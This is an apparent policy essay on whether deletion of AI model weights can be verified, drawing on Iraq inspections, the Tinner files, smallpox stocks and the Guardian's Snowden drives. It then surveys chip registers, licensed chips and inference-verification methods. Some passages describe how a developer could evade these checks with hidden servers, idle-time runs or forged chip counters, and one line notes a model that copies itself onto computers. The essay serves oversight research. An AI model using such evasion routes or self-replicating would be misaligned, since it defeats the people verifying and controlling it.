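Each inspection that found nothing should also have made a hidden stock seem somewhat less likely, as with the search of the imaginary developer's 200 staff. Blix warned against treating access to sites and the lack of dramatic finds as proof that Iraq had no hidden weapons. Governments already certain that Iraq had weapons made the opposite mistake and took the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

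### What the search after the war found

The Iraq Survey Group had advantages that UN inspectors never had, including control of the country and the chance to question captured officials. Its 2004 report judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds. It also judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent, but it could not document that the destruction was complete.

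The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs since 2004, all made before 1991. Many were corroded, and they did not amount to the active programme that the American government had described. But they show that a government can lose track of thousands of weapons, and that inspectors were right not to call the list complete.

The group also suggested that Iraq had done so little to clear up the doubts because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons, even though he also wanted sanctions lifted. A state that had deleted a powerful model might likewise prefer its rivals to suspect that it had kept a copy.

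The UN never finished accounting for the weapons Iraq destroyed without witnesses. According to NTI's *Iraq Missile Chronology* (2008), UNMOVIC shut down on February 29, 2008, because the Security Council had ended its mandate.

### If a developer deleted first

Suppose the imaginary developer hears that a deletion order is coming and, in good faith, wipes every copy it can find the night before the order arrives. Inspectors arrive a week later and try to verify the deletion using UNSCOM's methods.

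If the developer shredded its drives, inspectors could match any surviving serial numbers against purchase records, as UNSCOM did with the engines, but they could not read the drives to learn which had held the model. If the developer overwrote the drives and kept them, inspectors would find the same random data whether a drive had held the model or other files. Stray data in a flash drive's spare cells might show that the model had been there, like the traces of VX in the soil, but not how many other copies existed.

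The developer's logs might list every deletion, but they would be about as credible as Iraq's inventory of destroyed missiles, since in each case the party under suspicion wrote the record. Cloud providers' records would be stronger evidence because, like the Scud supplier's records, they come from a third party.

Even excellent deletion records would not show that every copy of a file was gone, because there is no known total to check them against. UNSCOM could start from 819 missiles because a factory had built and shipped each one. It had no such total for biological weapons, and it declined to present a balance because it had "no firm basis for either side".

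UNSCOM also had some experience with things that people can copy. Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 most of its technical manuals for making chemical weapons. UNSCOM could not count such documents, so it left them out of its balances and its list of priorities. In January 1996 inspectors found a simulation of a banned three-stage missile on a computer. Somebody had copied the files to floppy disks in 1992. The inspectors obtained some of the disks, and a forensic examination showed that these belonged to a larger set, but the inspectors never found the rest.

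A deletion order should therefore begin by forbidding deletion, as the judge did in the xAI case. The developer would declare its copies and disconnect them, and inspectors would check and seal them before anyone destroyed anything. Resolution 687 set out the right sequence but left the weapons in Iraq's possession. UNSCOM's first team did not arrive until June, so Iraq had two months to hide things. A developer could hide copies in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to be at the main sites when the order takes effect. Someone could steal or use the model before its destruction, so the sealed period should be kept short, but not skipped.

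If the developer has already deleted the model, the people who did it should write separate accounts of what they remember before anyone combines them into an official version. The first declaration should mark which figures are estimates. An amnesty for forgotten copies could also cover corrections to the developer's own account. After Kamel's defection, Iraq similarly let people hand in banned missile parts anonymously, which brought in more than a dozen gyroscopes. Iraq had also said that one engineer kept a set of three gyroscopes at home as a souvenir.

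## Has the destruction of anything easily copied been verified?

Inspectors in Iraq could count missile engines but not technical manuals, and the IAEA had little evidence that South Africa had destroyed its bomb drawings and software. Three other cases are closer to the deletion of model weights: the destruction of nuclear weapon designs in Switzerland, of stocks of eradicated viruses, and of a newspaper's copy of leaked intelligence files. Outside observers watched at least some of the destruction in each case, but they could not establish that no other copy existed, and other copies turned up in all three.

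### The Tinner files

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network that sold Libya enrichment equipment and plans for a nuclear weapon. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked for the network and, according to American officials, also helped US intelligence break it up. Swiss police searched their homes in November 2004. In the spring of 2006, IAEA experts found nuclear weapon plans in the seized material, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), an inquiry by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary body that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The plans consisted of 30 to 40 digital files, totalling a little over 200 pages.

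In August 2006 Switzerland's acting attorney general warned that the Tinner family might have hidden copies there or abroad. That October, officials noticed that the Tinners still had the originals of the data seized almost two years earlier, and police went back for them.

The United States wanted Switzerland to hand the weapon plans to a nuclear-armed state or, failing that, to destroy them. On November 14, 2007, the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of everything police had seized, including bank statements and shipping papers. The justice ministry argued that separating out the plans would mean showing them to more experts, who might still miss some.

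Officials spent the next six weeks gathering the material from several agencies into three rooms under police control. The IAEA asked them to keep the less sensitive papers temporarily, because these might identify network members it did not yet know about. It picked out about 20 binders, and American representatives checked that none contained nuclear secrets. Officials destroyed the rest between February 25 and 27, 2008, including any data that nobody could identify with certainty. The justice minister had told the delegation that the IAEA and the United States would jointly supervise the destruction. Officials destroyed the 20 binders on June 6.

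### Thirty-nine forgotten binders

That December, the prosecutor handling the case came across 39 binders of copies, including nuclear weapon plans, in the federal prosecutors' archive. Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales' *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) explains how they got there. In 2006 the federal police had copied their final report and its annexes, and offered the prosecutors a set. Someone in the office accepted it without telling the prosecutor in charge. Staff had no room for the binders, so they put them in the archive, behind a door with an alarm, and forgot about them. The operation had also missed copies that reached two federal courts during earlier proceedings.

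The parliamentary inquiry found no sign that the prosecutors had kept the binders on purpose, though their opposition to the destruction might have made a verifier suspect it. Police had made the copies before anyone proposed destroying the files, and the prosecutor reported the copies to the justice minister at once. The inquiry blamed poor checking. The head of the operation should have asked who had made, passed on, copied and stored each file, and those questions would probably have led to the archive.

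In March 2009 an IAEA expert went through the binders and marked the weapon plans, which filled 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates. The Swiss government hoped the IAEA would take these pages, but the agency refused and advised that destroying them was the safest way to stop anyone ever reading them. Judges wanted to keep them as evidence. In July 2009 an investigating magistrate had Bern's cantonal police search the federal police's offices, where they seized a safe that he thought contained the keys to the files.

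TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the government waited to destroy the copies until the judgments in the case were final, which a court confirmed in February 2013. IAEA representatives then supervised the destruction of everything except a few papers on uranium enrichment, which the IAEA had asked to keep. The process took more than five years from the first order, even though the government controlled every office involved.

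### Why experts expected copies abroad

The strongest evidence concerns the United States. According to the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss justice minister wrote in 2007 that six American intelligence agents had searched a Tinner home in June 2003 and copied all the electronic data. If the weapon plans were among that data, the Americans had them too, though perhaps without knowing it. Albright (2008) notes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the files were encrypted and that the Tinners apparently never told the CIA about the designs.

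American officials told the Swiss in 2006 that Khan had the plans digitised and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reports a similar finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, that someone in the network had apparently copied bomb designs onto computer disks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, says that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, "enabling easier use and dissemination".

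None of this identifies anyone else who had the designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received them, but the official inferred this from how the network did business. The Tinners were the most likely to know, and in 2008 they were refusing to tell Swiss investigators where the designs had gone.

The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the government must have known, when it gave the order, that copies of many of the documents existed elsewhere in Switzerland and abroad. Destroying the Swiss set still left one less place to steal them from. But the order also covered the business records, which were the best written evidence of who else might have the plans. The IAEA got a few extra months to read some of those records. An order to delete a model should preserve the records of who received it.

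### Smallpox

Anyone with a sample of the smallpox virus and a suitable laboratory can grow more of it. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. It knew of about 75 laboratories with the virus in the mid-1970s. By 1984 only two were supposed to have any, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The WHO had no power to search freezers, so it relied mostly on what laboratories and governments told it.

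Governments were not always truthful. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tons of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. If he was right, the WHO had entrusted half of the official stock to a country with a large undeclared one.

The best-documented forgotten smallpox samples were in the United States, the other country with an official stock. On July 1, 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, for a laboratory move when he found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. According to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*, the virus in two of the six was still alive.

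FDA (2016), a review of the incident, dates the vials to between about 1946 and 1964 from their labels. The building dates from 1968, so somebody must have carried the vials in, but the reviewers could not find out who had made them or how they got there. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no one person was responsible for its contents. The FDA had not done a full inventory in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated, or in 2003, when new US rules on dangerous germs took effect. The scientist who found the vials had been using the room since 1992.

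Once the vials were on a list, accounting for them was easy. The FDA review gives the fate of all 327. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took the six smallpox vials and ten others and destroyed them in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. This had apparently happened before, as the Washington Times (2014) quotes the CDC as saying that there was precedent for inviting the WHO in other cases of smallpox samples outside the two official stores.

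The forgotten vials resemble the test copies in the imaginary developer's personal folders. Nobody was hiding them, and a laboratory asked in 1980 whether it had any smallpox could have sincerely answered no. After 2014 the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous. A verifier would want the same kind of search, but a large AI company has far more folders to search than a laboratory has freezers.

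### Keeping the recipe

In the early 1990s scientists published the complete genome of the smallpox virus, partly because they expected the WHO to order the destruction of the last stocks. The genome is about 186,000 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome fits in less than 50 kilobytes.

A genome on a computer can't infect anybody, but laboratories can now turn one into a virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a longer genome, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. It is far too late to control copies of the smallpox genome sequence, so WHO rules control the DNA. They forbid anyone to build smallpox this way and allow only the two official laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the virus's DNA.

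The WHO's members once planned to destroy the last two stocks of smallpox virus by June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so. Destroying the stocks would eliminate the samples but not the instructions for making more.

Rinderpest, a cattle disease, was eradicated in 2011. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health asked laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to a few approved stores. Under a programme called Sequence and Destroy, scientists sequenced the virus genomes before destroying the samples. The Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed more than 3,000 samples in 2019. Researchers can try to rebuild a destroyed strain from its sequence if they need it again.

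Similarly, a developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps the training code and data could make a comparable model again. For a frontier model, this might cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than $100,000, until better algorithms lower the price. A deletion order should therefore specify whether the developer must also destroy the code and data. Leaving a copy of the weights is worse than leaving a genome, because running the weights takes no skilled laboratory work.

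### The Guardian's computers

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files about American and British surveillance. The Guardian kept a set in London. British officials demanded that the newspaper return or destroy it and threatened to go to court. Alan Rusbridger, the editor, told them that other copies existed abroad, including one with the journalist Glenn Greenwald in Brazil, and that the Guardian would keep reporting from New York. He preferred destroying the London set to handing it back or letting a court stop the paper's work.

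On July 20, three staff members took the computers to the basement and broke them up with angle grinders and drills. Two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, gave instructions, took photographs and provided a machine that erases drives with a strong magnetic field. The work took about three hours.

The technicians were very thorough about the machines in front of them. Privacy International, a campaign group that later examined the remains, found that the technicians had insisted on destroying the chips that control the keyboard, trackpad and power supply as well as the drives. Such chips can store far too little data to hold the files, but possibly enough to hold a password or an encryption key.

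They could be much less sure that these were the only copies in London. Nobody searched the rest of the building or the journalists' homes, so the government had to trust the Guardian. It knew there were copies abroad. Four weeks later, police at Heathrow Airport stopped David Miranda, Greenwald's partner, and took several storage devices. A senior British official told a court that the devices held about 58,000 secret British intelligence documents in encrypted form.

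Rusbridger called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism", and it did not stop the stories from being published. After it, though, foreign spies could no longer steal the London copy by breaking into the newspaper's offices or computers, which officials had said was another of their worries. The destruction also settled the dispute without a court case, which suited both sides.

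### What partial destruction is worth

| | Tinner files | Smallpox virus | Guardian drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders saw | Swiss officials destroying the files they had collected | The CDC destroying vials found in 2014, but few of the earlier destructions | Staff grinding up computers |
| What they had to assume | Swiss offices had handed over every copy | Laboratories knew what was in their freezers | The Guardian had no other copy in London |
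| What surfaced later | 39 binders, and copies in two courts | Six vials in Bethesda | Files that police took from Miranda |
| What it still achieved | Fewer places to steal the plans from | Far fewer laboratories from which the virus could escape | One less set for spies to steal |

The smallpox programme has the best claim to have been worth it. In 1978, when more laboratories still worked with the virus, it infected Janet Parker, a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, and killed her. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since that outbreak. If each laboratory had a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be

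1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53 percent

with 75 laboratories, and about 2 percent with two. The 1 percent is invented, but the benefit doesn't depend on finding the last vial. Any holder might have an accident or a burglary, so each one that gives up its stock lowers the risk.

Deleting most copies of a model would reduce the risk of theft in the same way. It would do very little to stop a holder who intends to use the model, because that holder needs only one copy. Whether incomplete deletion is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the government is more worried about theft from careless holders or use by determined ones.

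Three cases can't show how often this kind of destruction succeeds. Like the leaked AI models, they are well known partly because copies surfaced. If someone once destroyed every copy of a secret file, there might be nothing left to write about. The verifiers also had little power to look further. The Swiss could not search other countries, the WHO could not search anywhere, and GCHQ's technicians already knew that they were not destroying the last copy. None of these cases tested how much a verifier could find with broad legal powers, good records and several years to search.

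## If a copy survives, can it be kept from running?

Running a hidden copy takes a machine with enough memory and fast enough chips, and such machines are easier to count than files. A government that can't be sure it has destroyed every copy of a model could therefore try to control the hardware needed to run one.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett thinks keeping a surviving copy from running would be so difficult that governments should avoid ever needing to do it. His argument concerns models he calls "catastrophically dangerous", which could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help someone build a model that could, or do either after modification.

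Because verifiable deletion is, in Barnett's words, "an unsolved problem", rival states would have to assume that a copy might survive and watch for anyone running it. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to monitor every chip cluster large enough to run the model, including many far too small to train it.

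At a minimum, Barnett would monitor how the developer uses its chips and keep watching for attempts to take the weights out. Even that monitoring might fail, because someone could have taken the weights before it began. If the weights became public and could run on unmonitored hardware, he thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using them. He concludes that it would be "far less costly" never to train such a model.

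### What one hidden server could do

Nvidia's H200 chip, released in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The imaginary model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits on one server with 128 gigabytes left for processing requests. Training the model took 16,000 chips, 2,000 times as many as the server has.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, cite measurements for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Depending on the hardware, each chip produces around 10,000 tokens per second or fewer. For eight chips, that suggests a ceiling of

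8 × 10,000 × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 billion tokens per day

A single server running a larger model would probably fall well short of this. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate used earlier to estimate leaks through chatbot answers, it would produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day. That is roughly a billion English words, or the output of 320 AI agents running continuously at 50 tokens per second each.

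This is plenty for a small group with one project, such as searching software for security flaws, but far too little for a popular public service. Giving 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day each would take about 5,800 chips running around the clock at the same rate.

The difference between the eight chips needed to run the imaginary model and the 16,000 needed to train it is also the main reason that preventing training is easier than controlling use. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9 percent of them. The missing 1,000 chips would need about four years to repeat the model's 90-day training run, although better algorithms would shorten that time. The same chips could run 125 copies of the finished model immediately.

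Controlling the use of a surviving copy would be easier if the model were dangerous only when run at a large scale. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer. Barnett notes that if a dangerous amount of this work required very many chips, it might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitored.

### Registering the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett co-wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a detailed scheme for tracking chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H200's predecessor) into declared sites. They would register each chip's location, type and, where possible, serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days'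 notice before moving any chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory they need. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to confirm who holds them and where. They expect chips already in use to be harder to track, though inspectors could perhaps still trace many of them.

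Small clusters are the main weakness. According to the MIRI draft, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens.

Such a server would not have to be on the register. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so a server with eight H200s uses half the allowance. Someone could legally keep two of these servers in one room without declaring them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so one server able to hold the model would have cost somewhat more than $250,000.

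The draft sets its limit by speed because it is mainly aimed at training, and 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the amount of training it bans. For someone running a hidden copy, memory matters more. Barnett mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible response to training spread over many small sites. A cap of 500 gigabytes would also cover the eight-chip server and many machines that universities and small companies own. But an ordinary server with enough main memory can also run the model, at a small fraction of the speed, and such a server would not be in a register of AI chips.

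Future chips might block unauthorised use automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Like the Weight Custody Manifest, this design could tie encrypted weights to approved chips, but it wouldn't affect a copy that was already readable.

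A licence requirement could stop such a copy from running. The second processor could block certain workloads without a current licence, and disable the chip entirely if its owner missed a required update. If updates were due every three months, a hidden server would stop working within months. Petrie and colleagues say this design has several unsolved technical problems. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but the owner of a hidden server would be unlikely to bring it in for fitting.

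### Checking which model is running

Someone could also run a banned model on a registered server. In a working paper, Cankaya proposes a system that could allow only models on an approved list. The verifier would re-run random samples of the recorded work, as when searching a data centre's traffic for hidden copies.

Even when the operator is honest, running the same model twice on the same input can give different outputs. A chip adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling. Because it rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers.

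Their own method measures how large the differences are. A model gives each possible token a score, ℓ. The software then adds random noise, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

If the developer starts its random number generator from an agreed number, the verifier can recreate the noise and calculate each token's total. When the recorded token doesn't have the highest total, the verifier measures how far it falls short. Rounding usually causes small gaps, and a different model should cause larger ones.

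More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a version of the declared model with its weights reduced to four bits each. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the method missed some of the smallest ones in the largest model when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. A banned frontier model run in place of an approved one would probably be easier to detect than any of these changes, because its answers would differ more from the approved model's.

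*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the verifier can often demand an exact match. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, settings, and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions involved a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need identical chips.

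This doesn't slow the developer down. The only extra record the developer has to keep is the number of requests the chip is handling at each step. A developer might try to hide undeclared requests among declared ones, but the extra requests would often change the rounding. Sometimes they wouldn't, since four and five simultaneous requests sometimes gave identical results. Major software updates also changed the results, so the verifier would need matching versions.

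In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace re-running the calculation. Such a proof shows mathematically that the calculation is correct, and the verifier can check it without seeing the private data. But producing one is still far too slow. Based on figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after about 23 days of preparation.

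A cheating developer would run the banned model at quiet times, say that the chips were idle, and not submit the model's answers for checking. The verifier therefore has to account for the chips' time and memory as well as check answers. If an approved trillion-weight model almost fills a server's memory, a second model of that size won't fit. The verifier could use timed questions, like those used in memory wipes, to check that the approved model is still there.

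Accounting for how a chip spends its time is harder. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and that its owner can reset or forge its counters. They tested timed puzzles that a chip takes longer to solve when it is busy with other work, and they describe the results as indications of use, not proof.

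Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on how fast data can pass between servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between their servers, while answering requests took less than one megabyte per second. A limit of one megabyte per second would therefore block most large-scale training but still let people run a hidden copy.

| Control | What researchers have tested | Hardware used | Would it affect an undeclared server? |
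|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | No test of a full international register | None | Only if inspectors found the server |
| Chips that need a licence | A design by Petrie and colleagues | None | Yes, if its chips had the feature |
| Re-running with the same random numbers | Models with 8 to 30 billion weights, by Karvonen and colleagues | A100 and H200 | No |
| Exact re-running | Mostly parts of a model with 4 billion weights, plus one complete pass, by Cankaya | L40, L40S, A100 and H100 | No |
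| Limits on links between servers | Training and inference, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Two servers with two A100s each | No |

The methods tested on real chips work only on machines the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues say undeclared hardware is "fully outside" the scope of their design for recording a data centre's traffic. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring inference difficult because the verifier has to know about all the inference taking place. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely, which works only if no copy has left. A model that could find computers and copy itself onto them would make the problem harder, because nobody would have to decide to run it.

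If inspectors could not tell what a declared cluster was doing, the MIRI draft would require its owner to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. This would reliably keep banned models from running on those chips, but it would also stop approved ones.

### Models that already exist

The MIRI draft would let existing models keep running, as would Barnett's plan, which builds on it. The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, but by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than that. Many were open models that anyone could download, and the commentary on the draft says it isn't feasible to stop people from using them. The draft would instead limit how much people can change them, by capping any further training at 10^23 operations.

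This is a sensible compromise only if existing models are safe to run. The commentary relies on a judgment from August 2025 that running them would probably do little to help create superintelligence. The sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill have since said that current systems can automate research. If they are right, the draft would allow the use that worries Barnett most, on servers too small to need registering.

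Under the draft's emergency procedure, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the limit on unregistered clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. The commentary suggests that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. A server with exactly eight H200s would still be exempt, because the rule covers only clusters above the limit.

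### What an incomplete deletion can still achieve

Barnett sets a high standard because he asks what would satisfy a rival state that fears a catastrophe. A government with more modest aims could still benefit a lot from deleting the copies it can find.

Deleting the known copies could end mass use within days, even if another copy survived. The imaginary developer and its partners would wipe their 1,200 servers, and nobody could easily replace them in secret, because a public service needs customers and any of them could report it. Even if cheaper hardware let the service run on ten chips, it would still have to advertise. If the government was mainly worried about large numbers of criminals using the model for fraud, an incomplete deletion might solve most of the problem. It would do little about a covert state programme, which could give the model to a single weapons laboratory or hacking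 unit without offering it to the public.

Requiring deletion would also make keeping a copy riskier and more expensive. A company would have to hide a server and trust its staff not to report it, and it couldn't sell access to the model or admit to using it. With prison as a possible penalty, many companies would probably decide the copy wasn't worth keeping.

Falling hardware costs would weaken this deterrent. Holding the imaginary model in memory takes 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, but only eight H200s or four B300s, which came out in 2025 with 288 gigabytes of memory each. A smaller machine is cheaper and easier to hide, so the chance of being caught would fall even if the penalty stayed the same. Neither the cost nor the penalty would deter a state programme.

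The holder of a hidden copy would also lose the developer's updates and technical support, and the copy would become outdated. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. If a thief has to leak a model's weights over months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of them.

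A state's own engineers could make up for some of this. Based on the MIRI draft's figures, eight H100s could perform 10^23 operations, the most the draft would allow for further training, in about five months. Training takes more memory than running a model, so the engineers would need more chips or a method that adjusts only some of the weights. As hardware got cheaper, they could also run more copies, or run each one longer on a hard problem.

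A model loses value mainly because newer ones overtake it. If a treaty stopped developers from training better models, a hidden copy of a deleted model could remain the most capable in the world for years. Governments that agreed to such a halt would therefore need stronger evidence that no copy had survived than they would if AI development continued.
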